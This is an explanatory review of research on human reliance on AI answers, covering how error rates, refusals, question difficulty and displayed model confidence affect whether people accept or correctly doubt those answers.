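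People recognised that the hard questions were hard, and the models got more of them wrong, but people did not reject more of the answers. This happened even though participants could answer "I'm not sure", according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release from the lead researchers' university, Universitat Politècnica de València. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance. In Lee and See's terms it is poor resolution, because a large drop in the models' accuracy produced little or no drop in people's acceptance.

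However, participants in this survey judged whether answers were correct, not whether they would use them, so the results don't directly measure reliance. People can sensibly use an answer that is probably wrong if their own guess would be worse, but that doesn't justify marking the answer correct when "unsure" was an option.

### Why fewer refusals made errors harder to notice

When a model refuses to answer or produces gibberish, the user can see that it has failed. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted outputs into three categories (correct, incorrect and avoidant), while most tests of language models use two. As developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, avoidance fell sharply, and with GPT-4 it almost disappeared. These models correctly answered some of the questions that earlier models had avoided, but gave plausible wrong answers to many others.

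Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 hard questions right, gives no usable answer to 50 and gets 20 wrong. A newer one gets 50 right, refuses five and gets 45 wrong. The newer model is clearly more accurate, but its user has 45 wrong answers to catch instead of 20. The answers it does give are also slightly less reliable, since 47 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 40 per cent for the older model. (These figures are invented.) Zhou and colleagues track the change with the share of failures that take the form of a wrong answer:

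$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{avoidant} + \text{incorrect}}$$

In the example it rises from 29 to 90 per cent.

Much of the older models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it isn't evidence that they could identify questions beyond their ability. A larger share of the newer models' refusals were explicit statements of not knowing the answer, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. But these refusals were too rare, and refusals did not become reliably more common as questions got harder. If a model had declined the hardest questions, users could have inferred something from the fact that it answered the others. IBM's article on the study, *Large(r) language models*, warns that people without deep expertise in an area may get a false sense of the models' reliability because they can't spot the errors as easily.

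One possible remedy is to bring some refusals back. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work on a rule that replaces any answer below a chosen confidence, such as 80 per cent, with "I don't know". Earlier rules of this kind aimed to raise overall accuracy. Moros-Daval, one of Zhou's co-authors, also considers question difficulty, so that on easy questions a user would get either a right answer or "I don't know". This can only work if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, including on questions that look easy.

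### Does reliance rise with difficulty, and should it?

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' survey did not become more sceptical as questions got harder. In other experiments, people relied on AI more as tasks got harder.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson compared advice labelled as coming from an algorithm with advice labelled as coming from a crowd. As questions got harder, participants shifted towards the algorithm. They did so whether they saw one source or both, and the shift remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice and for participants' accuracy and numeracy.

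Those controls rule out the simplest justification, that the algorithm's advice was better. The experiments show that reliance on the algorithm rises, but not that the rise is excessive or harmful, because switching to an equally accurate adviser doesn't in itself make answers less accurate. Participants were also quicker to disregard bad advice from the algorithm than equally bad advice from the crowd, which is evidence against blind deference.

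*Dealing with Uncertainty*, an experiment by Salimzadeh and colleagues, provides stronger evidence for an unjustified rise in reliance. Participants relied on AI more, but less appropriately, on complex and uncertain tasks. If they had relied on it more because they could tell where it would help, appropriate reliance should have risen too. Their stated trust in the AI did not change with complexity or uncertainty. Raees and Papangelis describe a similar pattern across the studies they reviewed, in which people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more heavily, and inappropriately, as the task gets more complex.

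Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, report what looks like the clearest case, since their participants used an AI more when it was less accurate. Participants searched 2,000 social media posts on a map of a fictional city and tagged the ones that mentioned illness, to help trace an epidemic. After the first three tags, an AI suggested ten more posts to look at, and it updated its suggestions as the person went on. About 36 per cent of the posts concerned illness in the easy version, and about 9 per cent in the hard version. People working without the AI tagged a median of 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one, which confirms that the second was harder.

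Use of the AI's suggestions rose from 50 per cent in the easy version to 57 per cent in the hard version, although the suggestions were significantly less accurate in the hard version. The share of accepted suggestions unrelated to illness also rose, from 1.45 to 2.97 per cent. Ha and colleagues conclude that difficulty led people to overrely on the AI.

Their figures don't quite support that, because the second measure is the share of accepted suggestions that were wrong, not the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Suppose people accept every relevant suggestion and one in 20 irrelevant ones. If 20 suggestions in 100 are irrelevant, they accept 80 relevant ones and one irrelevant one, so 1.2 per cent of what they accept is wrong. If 40 are irrelevant, they accept 60 relevant ones and two irrelevant ones, or 3.2 per cent. The rate more than doubles even though people are just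 as good at telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

The measure of use also has a problem, because it counts any action on a suggested post, including marking it as irrelevant, and a less accurate AI suggests more irrelevant posts for people to mark. The rise was small in any case. Difficulty accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in use.

People also had a good reason to use the AI more in the hard version. One post in three was about illness in the easy version, but only one in eleven was in the hard version, so even a worse set of suggestions could save more time there compared with opening posts at random. Participants could also search by keyword, which would narrow the gap. Checking a suggestion meant reading one short post, and about 97 per cent of the suggestions that people accepted in the hard version were relevant, so most of the extra use was probably justified.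 People did seem to notice a problem, because they reported slightly less trust in the AI in the hard version even though they used it more.

These findings are consistent with the survey results on anagrams. When people can quickly check an AI's output, relying on it more for hard tasks does little harm. The experiment by Salimzadeh and colleagues suggests more harm when the task is complex and its outcome uncertain.

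### Newer models

According to a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, the mismatch between what people find difficult and what models get wrong, the lack of suitable refusals and the sensitivity to wording all persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so a specific failure by an older model, such as a wrong answer to a four-digit sum, is no guide to what a current model will get wrong.

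Language models still make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, at least in specialist work. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested seven systems on questions about the European Union's AI Act. The systems were correct less often on questions that an annotator had rated harder, with a moderate correlation. A language model graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it in all 50 of the decisions sampled. A lawyer's sense that a question is tricky is therefore still a useful warning, though the test didn't measure whether anyone would act on it.

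Research on people who check AI answers has moved towards studying what helps them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants vetted AI-generated answers that contained known errors. They had the full source document, a search tool that pulled out the most relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made this worse.

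Length is a rough measure of difficulty, but the result suggests that the problem has persisted after GPT-4. A longer answer contains more claims to check, so readers are most tempted to accept a ready-made verdict when checking takes the most work. The passages reduced that work and left the judgment to the reader, whereas the explanation supplied a judgment that the reader also had to check.

Other recent work also finds that people accept wrong answers, but does not show how the rate changes with difficulty. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, in which people answering reasoning and knowledge questions tended to take ChatGPT's output at face value even when it was wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that earlier research identified this overreliance but had no formal measure of whether a model's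 justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough. If one answer in 50 is wrong, someone who checks every answer will rarely find an error, so it may be reasonable to stop. But if the errors cluster in one kind of question, stopping altogether is a poor policy, and the person has to learn which kind to check. Anthis and colleagues tested whether people learn this from seeing an AI's mistakes.

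## Whether people learn where an AI fails: an experiment with diagrams

People who have seen an AI get some things right and others wrong might work out which of its answers need checking. But an AI doesn't fail only at things people find hard, so they can't judge it quite as they would a colleague. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes pockets of high competence and holes of high error that users can't see at first. This can make an AI hard to use well even if it is very good on average. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar.

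### Ten diagrams and a bid

Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The simplest diagram had three nodes in a row, and the most complex had seven nodes and a fork or another departure from a straight line. Before each result appeared, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned ten cents for each correct guess.

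The researchers planted one, three or five errors for each participant, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They showed the diagrams in roughly increasing or decreasing order of difficulty to make the pattern easier to notice. A summary at the end gave the tool's overall record.

Participants then saw eight new diagrams and bid on each for the chance to write a prompt for the tool. If the tool produced the right diagram, they won 50 cents. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, anyone whose bid matched or beat a randomly drawn price paid that price for the chance.

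Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, which makes a try worth 30 cents to her on average. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 35, she pays 35 cents for something worth 30. If she bids 20 cents and the price is 25, she misses a bargain. Bidding 30 cents avoids both mistakes.

People bid $0.27 on average after seeing the tool make one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant. With a 50-cent prize, these bids imply that people expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, while the tool had succeeded 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. Expected success fell by only 12 percentage points as the tool's success rate fell by 40.

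That doesn't prove that people learned too slowly. They already had opinions about AI, and ten diagrams should only partly change them. They also had to write their own prompts, and the tool's record with someone else's prompts is weak evidence of how well they would do.

### Failing at simple things

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because a surprising failure makes a tool seem unpredictable. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The gap was no wider when people saw several errors instead of one.

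This result does not rule out an effect. The standard error was about one cent, so the data fit anything from a slight difference in the opposite direction to one of about three cents in the expected direction, which is roughly how much two extra errors lowered the tool's value. The researchers also tested whether errors on simple diagrams lowered its value at least as much as two additional errors on complex ones, and found support in one of two comparisons. But they allowed a margin of five cents, more than the whole effect of two errors, so the hypothesis would be true even if it made no difference where the errors fell.

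Two other results were as expected. Which diagrams the errors were on had a significant effect on how participants' ratings of AI's usefulness changed over the study. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. This second result needs to be replicated, because it came from an exploratory analysis and only some of the 96 or so people in each of the six conditions belonged to the subgroup.

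Earlier work had given good reason to expect a difference. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) had participants review a classifier's decisions about whether each of 30 sentences described a laptop or a jacket. In three versions, the classifier got eight sentences wrong, giving it the same accuracy of 73 per cent in each.

| Where the eight errors fell | Classifications that participants agreed with | Accuracy that participants estimated |
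|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences ("lots of pockets and a hood") | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences ("a new cheap one") | 86% | 78% |

The estimates rise with agreement, which suggests that participants, who weren't told which classifications were wrong, counted the errors they noticed and noticed more of them on easy sentences. Some said that they agreed with the classifier when in doubt. Anthis and colleagues removed this difference in noticing errors by revealing the result of every attempt. Their experiment didn't reproduce the earlier result, but it also lacked that result's most likely cause, so the two don't contradict each other.

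In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) report findings that noticing can't explain. They asked people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics questions, told them how it had done on another question, and asked again. Failure on an easy question lowered people's predictions more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard question raised them more than success on an easy one. A teacher might reason this way about a pupil, but ChatGPT's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants had good calibration, in the sense used for single answers, since they expected ChatGPT to get 80 per cent right and it got 82. But they had next to no discrimination, because their predictions for particular questions explained almost none of the variation in its performance.

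The difference may come from how much evidence people had. Dreyfuss and Raux gave people one result, and they had to infer everything else from it. Someone who has seen ten results and a summary already knows how often the tool fails, so they learn less from the difficulty of the tasks it failed. Still, a later experiment by the same pair suggests that odd failures can change behaviour too. In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux describes a chatbot for parents that gave useless answers, misreading the question in more or less understandable ways. The less understandable misreadings damaged trust much more and made people less likely to ask again.

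Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation that distinguishes alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of failure fits what the user already expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people expect that and rely on it without hesitation. An unexpected pattern can also become clear, through experience or because it is easy to spot. In the experiment, only the failures on complex diagrams fitted expectations, but both patterns depended on something participants could see, so they may have been equally clear. If clarity matters more than alignment, that would explain why the bids were similar.

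The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and none of their conditions varied how clear the pattern of errors was. They suggest a follow-up experiment that varies it, either by tying the AI's errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making the errors random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one.

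### What a mean bid leaves out

The hypothesis about simple and complex errors concerned how much people would use the tool overall. Whether they learned where it fails is a separate matter, and the mean bid can't settle it. The eight diagrams in the bidding stage comprised two easier ones, four of middling difficulty and two harder ones. Here are three imaginary participants who each saw five errors:

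| What the participant learned | Bid on each easier diagram | Bid on each middling diagram | Bid on each harder diagram | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails on simple diagrams | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.40 | $0.25 |
| The tool fails on complex diagrams | $0.40 | $0.25 | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| The tool fails half the time | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

The first two have learned exactly where the tool fails, and the third has learned only how often it fails, yet all three have the same mean bid. Similar averages would therefore appear whether everybody or nobody had learned the pattern.

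Comparing the groups' bids on each diagram would distinguish these cases. The paper doesn't break down the bids by the diagrams' difficulty, but its data are public, so somebody could. Its appendix does show that participants generally expected the more complex diagrams to take more attempts. If people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid more on complex diagrams than on simple ones, they must have learned something from the errors, because complexity alone would lower those bids. The ten-cent guesses in the first stage could also show whether people picked up the pattern as they went, though the researchers included them mainly to keep participants engaged.

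The experiment shows that reliance changes with the number of errors people have seen, but not whether it tracks accuracy as tasks get more complex. Even if it did show that, the conditions were unusually helpful, because the errors were sorted by visible complexity and people were told about every failure. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice that an answer is wrong, so they can't learn from it.

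### From one question to the next

Other experiments have examined what people infer from one AI answer about another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then estimated the chance again. For most randomly chosen pairs, the second estimate was the same as the first, as might be expected when one question is about a television sitcom and the other is about arithmetic.

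People changed their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A statistical model trained on their responses estimated the chances at 46 and 32 per cent respectively. The model's predictions also matched the lopsided reasoning that Dreyfuss and Raux found. It predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would seldom affect expectations about advanced chemistry, but that a wrong one was more likely to.

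Such inferences can lead people to get worse results from a more capable AI. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who has seen the second model handle multivariable calculus will naturally trust it with single-variable calculus too. If she has 100 questions of each type, she will use the first model only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers, but she will use the second for all three types and get 100 wrong answers, all in single-variable calculus.

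They found a hint of this in real models. Of eight language models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user would rely on any answer with at least a 50 per cent chance of being right. It came last when the user required 99 per cent, though the difference was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the leader 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations came from the statistical model rather than from people using those systems, and all eight language models are now old. The calculus example doesn't depend on these results, because it applies to any AI that fails where users don't expect it to.

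### From one kind of task to another

People also seem to judge an AI's different abilities from a single overall impression. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected these abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed this process answer by answer in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants each did ten trials of each of three tasks with the same simulated assistant, for a total of 7,200 trials. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30 per cent for spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent for planning a day's travel and 90 per cent for questions about images, though current systems may do much better or worse. On each trial, participants answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated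 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much each result should change participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy. Suppose a man thinks the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if he had seen two right answers and two wrong ones. Another wrong answer makes two right out of five, so his estimate should fall to 40 per cent. Biswas and colleagues inferred how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their estimates. When the results came in, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the benchmark. The man in the example would fall to 45 per cent instead of 40.

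Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Some of this may reflect temperament, because people who generally trusted automation began every task with higher expectations. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted starting beliefs in an analysis that left out the final ratings from that task. Because the tasks came in random order, participants' experience on one task must have affected their expectations for the next.

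Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the assistant was the same each time and a poor record on grammar is at least weak evidence that an assistant is poor in general. The carry-over was also far from complete, and participants delegated more on travel and images than on grammar. Reliance may have followed accuracy here, but the AI's accuracy on each task was the same for everyone, so people might instead have preferred help with travel and images. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated, and at any given level of belief, people who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

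Carry-over does harm when it makes people avoid an AI that is good at the current task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two imaginary crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants were told that wind mattered a lot and temperature not at all for the easy crop, but they had to find the rule themselves for the hard one, and they did worse on it. After studying 20 past rounds and practising on ten more, they chose which predictions to hand to an AI.

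| AI's errors | Crop delegated | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systematic errors | Easy | 46% | 52% |
| Systematic errors on the hard crop | Easy | 35% | 41% |
| No systematic errors | Hard | 78% | 71% |
| Systematic errors on the easy crop | Hard | 73% | 82% |

(The two versions differed in how random the crops' needs were and in the kind of errors the AI made.)

In every row, the AI's forecasts for the crop in question were as good as possible, and almost everyone would have done best to delegate every time. Yet when the AI made errors on the hard crop, people used it about 11 points less for the easy one. Errors on the easy crop had no such effect on use for the hard one. The drop from 78 to 73 per cent could have been chance, and the rise from 71 to 82 per cent was significant, which surprised the researchers. Participants in the condition where use rose also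 reported more confidence in the AI's forecasts for the hard crop, perhaps because those forecasts looked better compared with its errors on the easy one.

People adjusted their use of the AI when it erred on the crop they were predicting, but they did so more sensibly when the crop was easy. On the easy crop, participants who could beat the faulty AI used it only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while those who couldn't still used it for about 55 per cent of their predictions. On the hard crop, everyone used the AI less, including people whose own predictions were worse than the AI's. Erlei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, arguing that without a rule to work from, participants couldn't judge how their own predictions compared with the AI's, even after seeing the results of 30 rounds.

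## Showing the AI's confidence: experiments with language-model answers

The people predicting the crops' water needs had to learn from past results how far to trust the AI. This would have been easier if the AI had shown how likely each forecast was to be right. Language models already produce numbers that can serve this purpose, because they write by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to "B" can be used as its confidence in B.

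Chatbots don't usually show users these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its text alone, and whether they do better when the wording reflects the model's confidence. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that January.

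### What the models' probabilities showed

In the main experiments, 301 participants each judged 40 answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, some at professional level. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions without lettered options, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

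One set of participants saw each answer with an explanation in the model's usual style, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then compared these estimates, and the model's own confidence, with the truth. They measured discrimination by AUC and calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate ECE, they grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps:

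$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and the trivia model and 0.60 for PaLM 2, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The participants received very little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were wrong.

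Participants were also worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Some of this overestimation probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them roughly evenly over the range of model confidence, so participants saw more low-confidence questions than a user normally would. The trivia model got 85 per cent of a wider sample right but only 63 per cent of the questions in the experiment. Someone who expected it to get 80 per cent right would have been close in ordinary use but badly overconfident here. This overestimation can't explain the low AUC, though, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change the order of the answers.

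Only the paper's calibration diagrams break these results down by confidence. They show that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident and the trivia model was somewhat underconfident. Participants judging the multiple-choice answers often gave high estimates that were much higher than the share of those answers that were right.

### Longer explanations convinced people without informing them

Another set of participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the level of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the other two lengths had medians of 34 and 115 words. The researchers assigned the styles without regard to the model's actual confidence.

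People gave the lowest estimates to answers that came with "not sure", higher ones to answers with "somewhat sure", and the highest to answers with "sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference.

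This makes sense if readers couldn't check the reasoning. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50 per cent were not measurably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons a model might write a confident explanation for an answer it has little confidence in. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also produce whatever text best fits the answer it has already given.

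### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The obvious remedy is to have the model write "not sure" when its confidence is low and "sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the answers whose randomly assigned wording happened to match the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
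| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUC, a large gain for changing a few words. Results were similar in a further experiment where the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure.

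The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.69 with those cut-offs but averaged 0.65 over all possible cut-offs. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording reliably matched its confidence, and people might learn to pay more attention to the wording if it did.

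Choosing the wording is also hard, because phrases that a developer could easily treat as interchangeable can lead to different levels of reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 per cent when it began "I'm quite sure it's".

The improvement in AUC is also weak evidence about the hardest questions, because the AUC for a whole test can rise without any improvement among the hard ones. Three phrases can sort answers into only three groups. If GPT-3.5 attaches "I am not sure" to 100 answers and 45 of them are right, the phrase doesn't help readers tell those 45 from the 55 wrong ones.

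### Better judgments, same accuracy

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They did no better than the models. They got 51 per cent right with GPT-3.5, which scored 52 per cent, and 45 per cent right with PaLM 2, which scored 47 per cent. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy.

Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, accepting about 86 per cent of its right answers and 78 per cent of its wrong ones. They had some sense of which answers to doubt, since the model was right on 39 per cent of the questions where they overruled it, compared with about half overall. But their replacements were right only 33 per cent of the time, so overruling the model slightly lowered their accuracy.

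The participants had no better answers to use in place of the model's. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without specialist knowledge got 35 per cent of similar questions right. The best cut-off for GPT-3.5 attached "not sure" to every answer with a confidence of 65 per cent or less. Even allowing for some overconfidence, many of those answers were more likely to be correct than a non-specialist's guess.

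Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) encountered this problem before chatbots were common, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Their 72 participants predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They made a prediction, received some information from an AI, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. For half of them, this information included the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of AI confidence between 50 and 100 per cent.

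Participants used the AI's prediction about as often at every level of confidence without the display, but used it much more when confidence was above 80 per cent with the display. Between 50 and 80 per cent the display made little difference, although people seemed to use the AI slightly less when its confidence was under 60 per cent. The pattern was the same even for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI before seeing its prediction.

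The display made people's reliance follow the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated, but it did not make their final predictions significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the AI was confident, people had usually made the same prediction already, so the display had few disagreements to influence. When the AI was unsure, people tended to be wrong too. People averaged 65 per cent accuracy alone and the AI averaged 75 per cent. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, though its lead was smaller when its confidence was low, so relying on it less in those cases could do little to improve accuracy.

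The explanation is convincing, but with 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. The researchers also hid marital status from the AI for some participants, so that these participants had information the AI lacked. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without that information (83 per cent against 84 on a separate test).

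### The rule a confidence display supports

Both experiments make sense in light of a simple rule: when you and the AI disagree, follow the AI if its chance of being right is higher than yours. Call the AI's chance $p$, the person's chance $h$, and the chance that both are right $b$. Then

$$P(\text{only the AI is right}) = p - b \qquad P(\text{only the person is right}) = h - b$$

Both expressions subtract the same amount, so the AI is the better choice exactly when $p$ is greater than $h$, regardless of how much their mistakes overlap or how many possible answers there are. Low confidence alone is therefore no reason to reject the AI's answer, because the person may be even less likely to be right.

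A confidence display shows people $p$, but they have to estimate $h$ themselves, and they are often bad at this. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, used a similar income task and found in a small study that people's confidence in their predictions was statistically unrelated to their accuracy. Someone who misjudges their own accuracy can understand the AI's confidence perfectly and still follow whichever of the two is less likely to be right.

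They therefore estimated $h$ by computer. Participants predicted 20 incomes, and software turned their predictions into a set of rules, which the participants could correct. For each new case, the software applied the rules to the ten most similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the person would have been right. In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, comparing this estimate with the AI's confidence picked the right one 76 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for a fixed rule of trusting the AI whenever its confidence passed 70 per cent.

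In the main experiment, with 293 people, Ma and colleagues either showed people estimates of how likely they and the AI were to be right, or used those estimates to change what people saw. For example, they asked for the person's own answer first when the person was more likely to be right. People relied on the AI more appropriately than when they saw only its confidence, especially when it was wrong, and their final decisions were more accurate. But the method needs a stock of similar cases with known answers, and people whose reasoning fits a few rules. Both are easier to find for predicting someone's income from five facts than for most questions people ask a chatbot.

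The alternative is to improve people's estimates of their own accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, first confirmed in a study of 94 people that a confidence display alone didn't help. With the display, people overrelied less but underrelied more, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers then tried three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence. Asking people why they might be wrong worked, as did giving them feedback on practice cases, but asking them to bet on their predictions did not. People who received no help thought their confidence was more appropriate than people in the two successful groups thought theirs was, although it was less appropriate.

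In the final study, everyone saw the AI's confidence, but only 57 people got the feedback and 60 did not. Those with feedback more often went with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, but they didn't accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones, and they were not significantly more accurate when they had first disagreed with the AI.

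Their final predictions were more accurate than both the other group's and the AI's, but the feedback seems to have taught them how to do the task as well as how to judge their own performance. They were right 78 per cent of the time before they saw any advice, already better than the AI's 75 per cent, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. This is encouraging for training, but it's only weak evidence that calibrated self-confidence makes people better at using AI.

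Showing an AI's confidence can also disturb people's confidence in their own judgment, which they are supposed to compare with it. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved with the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback reduced it but did not remove it. If an AI shows 90 per cent confidence and users become more confident in their own ability as a result, they may keep an answer they should have given up.

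People's confidence in their own answers affects whether they take AI advice, whether or not that confidence is justified. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered people's odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42 per cent. For someone with an even chance of switching, a one-point rise in confidence would reduce that chance to 37 per cent. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 50 per cent of the time. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by accepting all its answers.

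### An AI that is 60 per cent sure of everything

Even a perfect estimate of $h$ can't make up for a display that shows the same number every time. Suppose an AI answers 100 hard questions, each with several possible answers, and gets 60 right while showing 60 per cent confidence every time. The display's calibration error is zero, the best possible score, but its AUC is only 0.5.

A woman who uses this AI would get 46 of 100 questions right without it. She gets 70 per cent right on the 40 questions about subjects she knows, and 30 per cent right on the other 60. The AI is equally accurate on both kinds.

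| What she does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answers every question herself | 46 |
| Accepts every AI answer | 60 |
| Uses her own answer on the 40 questions she knows best, and the AI's on the rest | 64 |
| Uses her own answer on 40 questions picked at random, and the AI's on the rest | 54 |

The display is useful because it gives her a figure of 60 per cent to compare herself with, and she should use her own answer wherever she can beat it. But it doesn't help her pick out the AI's 40 mistakes, and the four extra right answers come entirely from knowing which subjects she is good at. If she only imagines that she knows, as in the last row, she would do better to accept all the AI's answers. Printing the same number once at the top of the screen would have worked just as well.

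Another AI might show 90 per cent confidence on half the questions and 30 per cent on the other half, and be right exactly that often. It also gets 60 out of 100 and has a calibration error of zero, but its AUC is 0.81. Even someone with a 46 per cent chance of being right on each question can beat the AI's score by accepting its 50 high-confidence answers and answering the other 50 themselves. They would get 45 right from the first group and 23 from the second, for a total of 68.

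A confidence display therefore helps people choose between answers only to the extent that its numbers differ. The numbers may differ a lot across a mix of easy and hard questions, which is how the models in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.75 or more. They vary much less among the low-confidence items alone, so the display is less useful there.

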